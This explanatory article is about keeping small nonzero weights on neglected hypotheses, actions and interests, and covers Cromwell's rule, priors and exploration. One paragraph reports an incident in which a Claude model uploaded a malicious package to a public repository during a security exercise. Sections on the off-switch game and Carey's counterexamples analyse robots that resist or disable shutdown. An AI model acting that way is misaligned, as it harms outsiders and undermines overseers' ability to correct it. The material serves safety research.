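# Keeping a small nonzero weight on neglected possibilities and interests in AI systems

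## Where a weight of zero can enter an agent

Keeping a small nonzero weight on neglected possibilities and interests is a precaution in statistics and in the design of AI systems. A *weight* is the number by which a possibility, action, interest or person counts in an agent's beliefs, choices or objective. If something has a weight of exactly zero, the agent behaves as if that thing did not exist and may never find out that this was a mistake. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, advises against giving a prior probability of 0 or 1 to anything but logical truths and falsehoods. Engineers often make learning agents choose a random action with a small probability, which they call epsilon-exploration. Some designs for systems that serve many people reserve a minimum share of the objective for each person.

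### Beliefs, policy and objective

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. It can be described in three parts. Its *beliefs* are probabilities over hypotheses about the world. Its *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Its *objective* is a score for outcomes, usually with separate weights for speed, safety and each person the outcome affects. A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf the agent acts, so an objective may contain one weight per principal. The survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office cleaning robot as its running example. Such a robot might hold a 90% probability that a stain is coffee, reach for the mop four times out of five, and score itself by how much dirt remains.

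Few modern systems store these parts separately. A large language model is a single network, and nobody can read off its prior or its objective. Describing the parts separately is still useful because a zero in each has a different cause and needs a different fix.

Beliefs change by Bayes' rule. The most convenient version here uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

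P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last factor is the *prior* odds, before the evidence, and the left side is the *posterior* odds, after it. The factor between them, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better H predicts the evidence than its negation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example with real figures. Of 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during that year, so the prior odds that a randomly chosen one died were about 0.0088. Suppose the person was 75 or older. That was true of 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The posterior odds are then about 0.089, so this one fact raises the probability about ninefold, from less than 1% to 8.2%.

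Beliefs and objective meet in the formula for expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome o counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A weight of zero can enter through the choice rule. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under this rule, the walker takes the umbrella, and leaving it at home gets probability 0.

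### How a zero gets in

A zero in an agent's beliefs often starts as a modelling decision. Suppose a programmer lists coffee, ink and mud as the hypotheses a cleaning robot will consider for a stain, and leaves out acid. If the listed probabilities add up to one, acid has a probability of zero, and no sensor reading will ever raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Lindley's argument starts from this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the same result as a consequence of Bayes' rule. It also explains that a hypothesis's posterior drops to zero when evidence arrives that was impossible under it. That zero is better justified because the hypothesis has failed a test, whereas a hypothesis with a prior of zero was never tested. Even a careful modeller can leave out the true hypothesis. Doctors may not yet have identified every disorder that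 could explain a patient's symptoms, and test results can then point overwhelmingly to the best candidate on the list while the true one is missing from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bayesians disagree about whether such a zero is irrational, because they disagree about whether coherence alone requires a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every claim that could be true or false.

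A policy can give an action zero probability even though nobody excluded it. Suppose a robot can scrub a floor or steam it, and always picks the method with the higher estimated value. Its initial estimates are 5 for scrubbing and 4 for steaming. Scrubbing does return about 5, so the robot keeps scrubbing. Steaming would return 10, but the robot never tries it, so its estimate for steaming stays at 4.

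Caution produces the same pattern. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that refuse any action whose expected risk exceeds a limit. It finds that they never test some possibly optimal actions because their initial beliefs always put the risk above that limit. The experiments compared priors for the chance of slipping into an unsafe state while moving away from it, including one of 1% and another of 6.25%. Neither is zero, but the agent with the higher estimate would probably have rejected moves near unsafe states that the other agent made.

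A similar loop can occur in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models on mathematics and code. The model writes a batch of answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Under the usual scoring, equally correct answers in a batch receive equal credit. As Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) point out in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, a type of solution therefore receives credit in proportion to how often the model samples it, and a type that is never sampled receives none. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that as probability concentrates on the model's top candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the expected number of distinct answers falls to one, however many answers the model writes. They also observed this concentration during training,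 with the top candidate coming to dominate as plausible alternatives lost probability.

A weight of zero usually enters an objective because the designer did not think to mention something. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. The most effective route goes through a vase of water, and the reward contains no term for vases, so the robot will probably knock it over. An objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and a truly indifferent agent would accept any amount of breakage for even a tiny gain on the task. The reward here is a *proxy objective*, one that omits or distorts part of what the designer wanted. An objective can omit people in the same way, for instance when it adds up the comfort of an office's staff and has no term for visitors.

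### Why the weight does not come back

In each of these cases, the agent can run as designed indefinitely and may never restore the missing weight, but the reasons differ. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero. The steaming robot only lacks data, so its zero is easier to correct. If scrubbing began to return less than 4, the robot would switch to steaming and learn the truth, and somebody could also give it the records of other robots. Data does not change an objective, so the robot with the box may predict with complete accuracy that the vase will break and still give the vase no weight. Amodei and colleagues class this as a wrong objective, harmful "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and distinguish it from cases where the objective is right but the beliefs are poor.

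Designers can, however, move the problem from the objective into the agent's beliefs. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, written with particular training situations in mind. If the reward function omits vases, the agent need not conclude that they are worthless, since the training room may have had none. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible true objectives and updates them on evidence. But Bayes' rule can't add an objective that the prior leaves out, so if every candidate objective ignores vases, no observation will lead the agent to value them.

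The downside of a nonzero weight also depends on where it enters the agent. Holding a 1% probability that the stain is acid does no harm until it changes a decision. Trying every action now and then means actually performing it, and a robot experimenting with mopping could put the wet mop in an electrical outlet. A weight on the vase adds some time to every trip the robot makes around it.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it gave too little probability to a possibility or too little weight to someone's interests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing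 repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation. That looks like too little probability on the surroundings being real. But when the investigators reran the episode with clearer signs of reality, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm and acted much as before, which looks more like too little weight on harm to outsiders. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that neither weight was exactly zero, since with a zero in either place the model should have continued despite that evidence. Anthropic's own diagnosis included both biased reasoning and recklessness.

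### Positivity, floors and effects

*Positivity* requires only that a weight exceed zero. A *floor*, written ε, is a stronger requirement that sets a fixed positive minimum for the weight. Because probabilities add up to one, a common floor on n alternatives can be at most 1/n, and infinitely many hypotheses cannot share a floor.

A language model can give an answer a positive probability that is too small to be useful. The model turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token i the probability exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). With finite scores this is never zero, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit has some positive probability, both before and after training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore uses a positive threshold ε to measure which answers a model can reach in practice. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance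 of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q of one in a million and 1,024 attempts, that is about 0.1%, so the answer is absent for most purposes. A floor of one in a thousand on q would raise the chance to about 64%.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 × (1 − p) when the probability of rain is p, and carrying it is worth 5, so carrying it is better only when p is above 0.5. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.4, a four-hundredfold increase, doesn't change the decision, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 does. If getting wet were a disaster worth −100,000, the threshold would fall to about one chance in twenty thousand.

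Changing the utilities can reverse the decision even if the probabilities stay the same. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the outcomes keep their order, but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry and unburdened 8. At the original 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. A floor on a probability therefore does not constrain the utility it is multiplied by.

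### Three questions about floors

A floor on the weights can protect only what somebody has already listed, and the evidence it produces may be of the wrong kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, acknowledges that exploration may be the only source of data on some actions. It then gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, who has to convince the interviewer that they would not steal. Stealing as a rare random experiment might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no sense in punishing a one-off anomaly. Stealing as normal behaviour would ruin the applicant's reputation. An agent that stole only as an experiment would therefore learn the value of a rare random theft, when it needed to know the value of stealing as normal behaviour.

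Anyone who can inflate the stakes attached to a possibility can exploit an agent that never gives it zero probability. In Pascal's wager, eternal life has infinite value, so any nonzero probability that God exists is enough to settle the decision. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger gets the same result by claiming large enough stakes. Some philosophers respond by treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, which conflicts directly with Cromwell's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this proposal among the rivals to expected utility. Minimum weights for people can also be exploited if someone can obtain one by falsely claiming to be a principal.

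A uniform floor can add noise because it also raises the probability of many options that are unlikely for good reason. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that training eliminates some rare tokens that open useful lines of reasoning, while other rare tokens are irrelevant to the text. The useful ones had higher probabilities on average, so the researchers used probability to filter out the irrelevant tokens and protected only those that remained. Test accuracy was 2.66 percentage points higher than with the comparison methods.

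## Cromwell's rule: why a prior probability of zero is permanent

On 3 August 1650, Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley named his rule after this letter. In his book *Making Decisions*, he advised leaving a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese. One in a million would be enough, but if you assigned it zero, even an army of astronauts carrying samples of the cheese would "leave you unmoved".

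### The argument

Written out, the case for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero.
2. Any judgement about the empirical world may be mistaken, including the judgement that something is impossible.
3. An agent should be able to correct a mistake if the evidence against it is strong enough.
4. Therefore an agent should give no empirical claim a prior of zero. It should give none a prior of one either, since the claim's negation would then have zero.

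A prior probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule, because updating only multiplies the prior. Someone who rules out that the moon is made of green cheese can still react to astronauts returning with samples of the cheese, but only by raising the probability of some other explanation, such as fraud. If the person had ruled out every other explanation too, the samples would have had a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would give no answer.

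Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who thinks the stranger picked at random starts with a probability of 1/3 for the two-headed coin and reaches 80%. An observer who is sure that the coin is fair stays at zero however many heads come up. A single tail would also send the first observer to zero if they were certain they had read the toss correctly, because a two-headed coin can't land tails. If they instead allow a 0.1% chance of misreading it, the tail reduces the odds on the two-headed coin from 4 to 1 to about 1 to 125, and ten more heads raise them to about 8 to 1. So Cromwell's rule also applies to the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis.

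The argument's weakest premise is that an agent should be able to correct its mistakes. A Bayesian who thinks rationality requires only coherence can reject that recommendation. The argument also supports only a prior above zero, so a prior of one in a trillion satisfies it.

People do not always stay at zero. In *Quantum probability updating from zero priors (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) gave participants a story about stolen jewellery in which the owner's husband and son seemed beyond suspicion, then supplied information that made some of the unlikely suspects likely. In 20% of cases, participants went from a probability close to zero to a very high one in a single step, further than Bayes' rule allows. The researchers model this with the mathematics of quantum probability, in which a belief is a vector and evidence projects it onto a new direction.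 In their example, a detective initially suspects only two people, and evidence pointing midway between the second suspect and a third raises the third's probability from zero to one half. This works only because the modeller has already included a dimension for the third suspect. A simpler explanation is that participants threw out their first estimates and started again, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

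### Can an agent be certain of logic?

Lindley exempted logical truths, as the axioms of probability require. The axioms give "A or not A" a probability of exactly 1, so an agent that assigns it less is incoherent. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts. An agent can make a mistake in a long calculation or accept a faulty proof, and if it treats the result as certain, it can't recover from the error.

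Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish a logical truth, such as 17 × 23 = 391, from the empirical claim that a particular processor has just multiplied 17 by 23 correctly. Cromwell's rule applies to the empirical claim without any extension. Some difficulty remains, because an agent unsure whether the product is 391 or 381 does not fit the standard axioms, which assume that it already knows every logical truth. The exemption for logical truths suits an ideal reasoner, but a real computer should treat the output of its own reasoning as evidence that might be wrong.

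### What a small prior costs

Suppose each observation favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, its odds are about even after six observations and about 1,000 to 1 in favour after nine.

| Observations | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 1 in a trillion | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 0 |
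| 6 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0 |

Making the prior a million times smaller requires only six more observations, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight. But each observation must add new evidence, and six readings from one miscalibrated sensor may provide little more than one reading would.

The same logarithm limits how much worse an agent predicts because it gave the truth a small prior. Log-loss scores a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what then happened, so a forecast of 50% for an event that occurs costs 0.69 and a forecast of 1% costs 4.6. Adding up these losses over a sequence of observations x gives −ln of the probability assigned to the whole sequence. A Bayesian agent with several hypotheses ν predicts with their weighted average, called a *mixture*:

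ξ(x) = Σ w_ν × ν(x)

Suppose μ is the true hypothesis, with weight w. The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so:

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w)

The agent's total log-loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) more than that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start, but if w is zero there is no bound. For w of one in a million the bound is about 13.8, and for one in a trillion about 27.6. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out, the bound is a constant and covers the hypothesis that turns out best in hindsight, so the argument does not need μ to be true. Over 10,000 forecasts, an extra loss of 13.8 averages about 0.0014 per forecast.

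*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) extends the result to decisions based on the forecasts, provided each decision's loss is between 0 and 1. The square root of the Bayesian agent's expected total loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) higher than the square root of the expected total loss of an informed agent, who knows the truth. When w is one in a million, this difference is at most about 5.3. The Bayesian agent would then expect to lose at most about 28 in total if the informed agent expected to lose nothing, and at most about 10,500 more, or 1%, if the informed agent expected to lose a million.

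Both bounds assume that no single mistake is ruinous and that the evidence arrives whatever the agent does. Neither bound holds for an agent that could destroy something irreplaceable before its sixth observation. An agent with a dogmatic prior expects disaster from every action it hasn't tried, so it may never gather the evidence.

### Pseudocounts

Estimating probabilities by counting produces zeros all the time. A cleaning robot that has seen 200 stains, none of them acid, would put the probability of acid at 0/200. The usual remedy is to add an imaginary observation, or *pseudocount*, to every category. With n real observations, n_i of them in category i, and m categories, the estimate becomes:

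P(i) = (n_i + 1) / (n + m)

If the categories are coffee, ink, mud and acid, acid now gets a probability of 1/204, or about 0.5%. The two-category version is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from a uniform prior over the unknown frequency. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident.

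Pseudocounts keep every estimate above zero but set no fixed minimum, since the estimate for an unseen category keeps falling as the sample grows. They can also be far too large. For a 1,000-word text that uses 400 different words from a vocabulary of 50,000, adding one to every count gives the 49,600 unseen words 97% of the probability. Adding 1/50,000 instead gives them about 0.1%.

The rule doesn't help with some hypotheses. Under Laplace's uniform prior, the claim that the sun rises every day without exception has probability zero, so no number of sunrises can support it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this the zero prior problem, and it arises whenever a prior is spread smoothly over infinitely many values. Adding a category for "something else" doesn't solve the problem of unlisted causes either. Until someone specifies what that category contains, nobody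 can say how likely the evidence would be under it, so nobody can update its probability.

### A grain of truth

Two people with different priors who watch the same events will often come to agree. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that under a certain condition they must, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states for two forecasters, P and Q. If P gives a positive probability to every event that Q does, then Q is sure, with probability one, that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. For P to be sure of this as well, Q must also give a positive probability to every event that P does. The forecasts converge in *total variation*, which means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero.

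A forecaster can meet the condition by giving the true process some positive weight, called a "grain of truth". If P is a mixture that includes Q with positive weight w, then P(A) ≥ w × Q(A) for every event A. So if Q is the true process, a forecaster who uses P learns to predict it.

Two forecasters can give every finite observation a positive probability and still never come to agree. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 70%. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but the gap between them stays at 1 forever because each gives probability zero to the other's long-run frequency.

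Learning doesn't always require a positive prior probability on the exact truth. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89%, watching a coin whose true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, both put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 64%, and the gap between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Both had spread their priors smoothly over all possible rates, so each had given a rate of exactly 65% a probability of zero. They still learned because they had given every small interval around 65% a positive probability.

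Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied the idea to players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and chooses the best reply to those beliefs. If the beliefs give the others' actual strategies a nonzero probability, the players eventually predict each other's play accurately. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

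This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the others, so the strategies that players consider possible must include the best replies to beliefs about those same strategies. The economist John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that in many games seemingly reasonable requirements of this kind cannot all hold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class of strategies that works. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to any reasonable prior over the class. Their construction relies on an idealised oracle that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and randomises when a definite answer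 would contradict itself.

A player with a grain of truth will accurately predict what actually happens, but may still make bad choices. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) finds that a Bayesian player may keep playing badly if the players don't know the rules of the game. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the main obstacle is that players may believe that exploring is too dangerous. Play does converge if each player uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were true.

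### The off-switch game

In AI safety, the requirement of a nonzero prior became part of an argument that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot with a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot tries to maximise U but has only a prior over it. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

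A rational human allows the plan exactly when U is not negative, so waiting screens out the harmful cases. Its advantage over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

Here E[U | U > 0] is the average value of the plan in the cases where it helps. The robot gains by waiting (Δ > 0) only if it gives nonzero probability both to the plan being good and to it being bad. A robot that is certain of U should wait only if the human never makes a mistake.

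In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant considers booking a hotel for its user and thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would refuse in the 10% of cases where she dislikes the hotel. The advantage of 0.5 is the 10% chance of harm multiplied by the average harm of 5. If the assistant put the chance of the same average harm at one in a million, asking would gain 0.000005, and the harm from almost any delay would outweigh that gain. A nonzero probability of harm makes the incentive to defer greater than zero, but it can still be too small to matter.

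Raising the robot's uncertainty strengthens the incentive, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an underconfident agent will be ineffective, just as an overconfident one will be hard to correct.

### Carey's counterexamples

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right prior and the right model of how its actions affect people. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens after a programming error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. A system is *incorrigible* if it resists correction or shutdown.

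In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot assigns each a probability of 50%. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty robot values it at +54 and takes it whatever the human says. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative under any strategy.

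Adding a shutdown order doesn't help. The faulty robot is unsure about θ, in line with the theorem, but it values continuing at either 2 or 54 and stopping at 0. No order can convince it to stop, because the true reward function isn't among the possibilities it considers.

Some weight on the correct sign could have helped only if it was large enough. Suppose the robot expects people to order a shutdown once in 200 times when it is needless and almost every time when it is necessary. With a 1% prior on the correct sign, a shutdown order reduces the estimated value of continuing to about −11, and the robot stops. With a 0.1% prior, the estimate is still about +21, and the robot continues. The prior needed for the robot to stop is close to 0.6%. A second, independent order would lower that threshold a lot, for the same reason that repeated observations raised the probability of the one-in-a-million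 hypothesis.

Carey doubted that designers could supply the missing weights in advance, since they would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter. Another of his robots treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so no prior can help it tell them apart. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a self-modifying agent could create this kind of gap by discarding concepts such as consent or harm because they seem unnecessary for its task. It would then treat human corrections about them as noise.

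Carey preferred a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately from everything else. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order changes the game's value from a loss to 0.9. The faulty robot can still defeat the module if it finds a route that avoids the point where people can press the button. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it stop even when it is working properly.

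### Later replies

Later work has mostly questioned how the robot learns from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, with the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off. In Neth's hotel example, let ε be the chance that the user's answer is the opposite of what she wants. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better by booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

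Cromwell's rule therefore supports both sides of this argument, because under it the assistant should allow both that it may be wrong about the hotel and that the user's answer may be misleading. Setting the second probability to zero would restore the guarantee, but Neth argues that an agent with such a poor model of people would be seriously handicapped. The balance between the two probabilities depends on the prior, which designers may find as hard to specify as the reward function it was supposed to replace. The proof also requires the robot to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and no physical machine should be certain of that.

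An AI may not defer even to a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have a reason to disable its off switch when it and the human see different information. Including the true goal among those the robot considers is not enough either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person whose action would be optimal under two different goals. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to like only tea or to like any hot drink, in which case they would choose tea or coffee at random. If the person likes only tea and makes tea, the robot's belief in the true goal rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and this choice can't raise it further however rational the person is.

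Some researchers still defend uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, and raises the question of whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that would not require uncertainty about the objective. Thornley's agent would have no preference between shorter and longer runs of activity, so it could accept being switched off without suspecting that its goals were wrong.

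## How many possibilities can be given a nonzero probability

Cromwell's rule requires a nonzero probability for every empirical claim, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can add up to at most 1. At most 1/ε of these claims can therefore have a probability of ε or more. If the minimum is one in a million, at most a million claims can have it, since a billion would require a total probability of 1,000.

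The number of possibilities grows quickly because hypotheses combine. A robot with 20 yes-or-no questions about a room faces 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, too many for each to have a probability of at least one in a million. The robot could still give every single answer at least 1%, since answers to different questions don't exclude one another. But if the questions are independent, the least likely full set of answers could then have a probability as low as 10^−40. The designer therefore needs to specify which set of alternatives a floor applies to.

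### Infinite lists and the universal prior

A set is *countable* if its members can be put on a numbered list, which may be endless. An endless list of rival hypotheses can't have a floor, but it can still have positivity. For example, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reach zero and add up to 1. Whatever weights the designer picks, at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of one in a million or more, and the rest must have less.

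How fast the weights shrink makes a large difference to hypotheses far down the list. If each weight is half the one before, hypothesis number 1,000,000 starts with a probability of 2^−1,000,000. If each observation favours it by 10 to 1, it needs about 301,000 observations to reach even odds. The weights 1/(n(n+1)) also add up to 1, but with them the same hypothesis starts at about one in a trillion and needs only 12 such observations. Only hypotheses 2, 3 and 4 start with less weight than they would under halving.

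Somebody still has to decide the order of the list. The standard answer is the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 and which favours hypotheses with short programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define a universal prior as one that gives a positive weight to every environment in a very broad class, roughly all those that a program can simulate, with a total of at most 1. The usual weights are:

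w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis ν, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The formula can be pictured as feeding a computer random bits as its program, so that a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1 as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.

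Under this prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its weight w and adds only about 0.69 to ln(1/w), the bound on total log-loss. The claim that the sun rises every day had probability zero under Laplace's uniform prior, but it has a short program and so gets a useful weight here. According to Arbital, sensible universal priors never seem to give any future observation a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because they always include some hypotheses in which the future departs from the past.

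No algorithm can compute K for every hypothesis, so practical systems have to approximate it. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also round small weights to zero. The standard 64-bit format does this to positive numbers below about 2^−1075, so a program of 1,100 bits, or roughly 140 characters, would get a weight of zero unless the programmer stored logarithms instead.

### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. A program in one universal language can begin with an interpreter for another, so switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, switching languages could reduce a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. For an agent that only makes predictions, this adds at most about 693 nats to its total log-loss, which is a lot if the agent makes only a few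 forecasts but becomes very little per forecast as it makes more.

An agent that also acts has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior, and showed that an unlucky choice of language can make it follow almost any policy. For example, the policy could be to sit still, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The prior could put a weight of 0.5 on a world that behaves normally until the agent moves and then gives no reward ever again. It could spread another 0.005 over all the hypotheses of an ordinary universal prior, so that each keeps a positive weight.

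While the agent sits still, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. The agent stays 99% sure that moving would be punished. Moving is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, and the agent will stay put as long as it expects more than 0.01 from sitting still. For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also constructed a language whose prior makes every action look equally good. Both priors give every hypothesis in the class a nonzero probability, so meeting that condition alone doesn't ensure sensible behaviour.

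### Darts, coins and physical constants

Unlike programs, the points on a line can't all be put on a numbered list. Suppose someone throws an infinitely fine dart at a line. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) proves that ordinary probabilities can't give every possible landing point a positive value. His proof applies the 1/ε budget repeatedly: at most one point can have probability 1, at most two can have 1/2 or more, and at most n can have 1/n or more. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some n, so all the points with positive probability fit on one numbered list. The uncountably many other points each have probability zero or no probability at all.

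The same problem arises with an endless series of fair coin tosses. The probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2^n for every n, so no positive real number is small enough to be that probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives the more realistic case of a physical constant whose exact value experiments have only narrowed down to a range.

These examples conflict with *regularity*, the principle that rationality requires positivity, so that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what it considers impossible. Rudolf Carnap and Abner Shimony were among its early supporters, and in 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended it. Lewis argued that someone who violated it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Skyrms argued that an agent that gives zero probability to a dart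 hitting a certain point should consider it fair to promise, for free, to pay a dollar if the dart hits that point, even though it could lose the dollar and has nothing to gain.

Lewis and Skyrms proposed infinitesimal probabilities to reconcile regularity with the dart and coin examples. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson had constructed the *hyperreals*, a number system that adds infinitesimals to the real numbers, including positive ones smaller than every positive real. The dart's probability of hitting a given point could then be an infinitesimal δ, and its probability of hitting one of two given points would be 2δ.

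### Williamson's coins

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals can't solve the coin problem. Imagine that somebody tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and starts tossing another fair coin one second later. Let A be the event that the first coin always lands heads, A′ the event that it lands heads on every toss after its first, and B the event that the second coin always lands heads. In Easwaran's presentation, the argument runs:

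1. P(A) = P(B), since both are endless runs of heads and the starting time shouldn't matter.
2. P(B) = P(A′), since these two runs consist of tosses at the same moments.
3. P(A) = ½ × P(A′), since A also requires heads on the first toss.
4. Therefore P(A) = ½ × P(A), which is possible only if P(A) = 0.

The algebra in Williamson's argument works for infinitesimals too, so their defenders have to reject one of its premises. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) gives each infinite sequence the same infinitesimal probability and repeats the philosopher Ruth Weintraub's objection that the argument relabels the tosses in a way that such probabilities do not allow. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, concludes that an assumption about shifting a sequence of tosses fails and that regularity survives. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) accepts the consequence in its theory,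 where starting the tosses one flip later doubles the probability of all heads.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, question the mathematical model behind the premises. If the tosses have the ordinary labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, removing the first leaves a sequence just like the original, but if the number of tosses is an infinite hyperreal integer, removing one leaves strictly fewer. Nobody knows whether an infinite sequence of physical events exists, so Bottazzi and Katz see no physical reason to insist on the ordinary labels.

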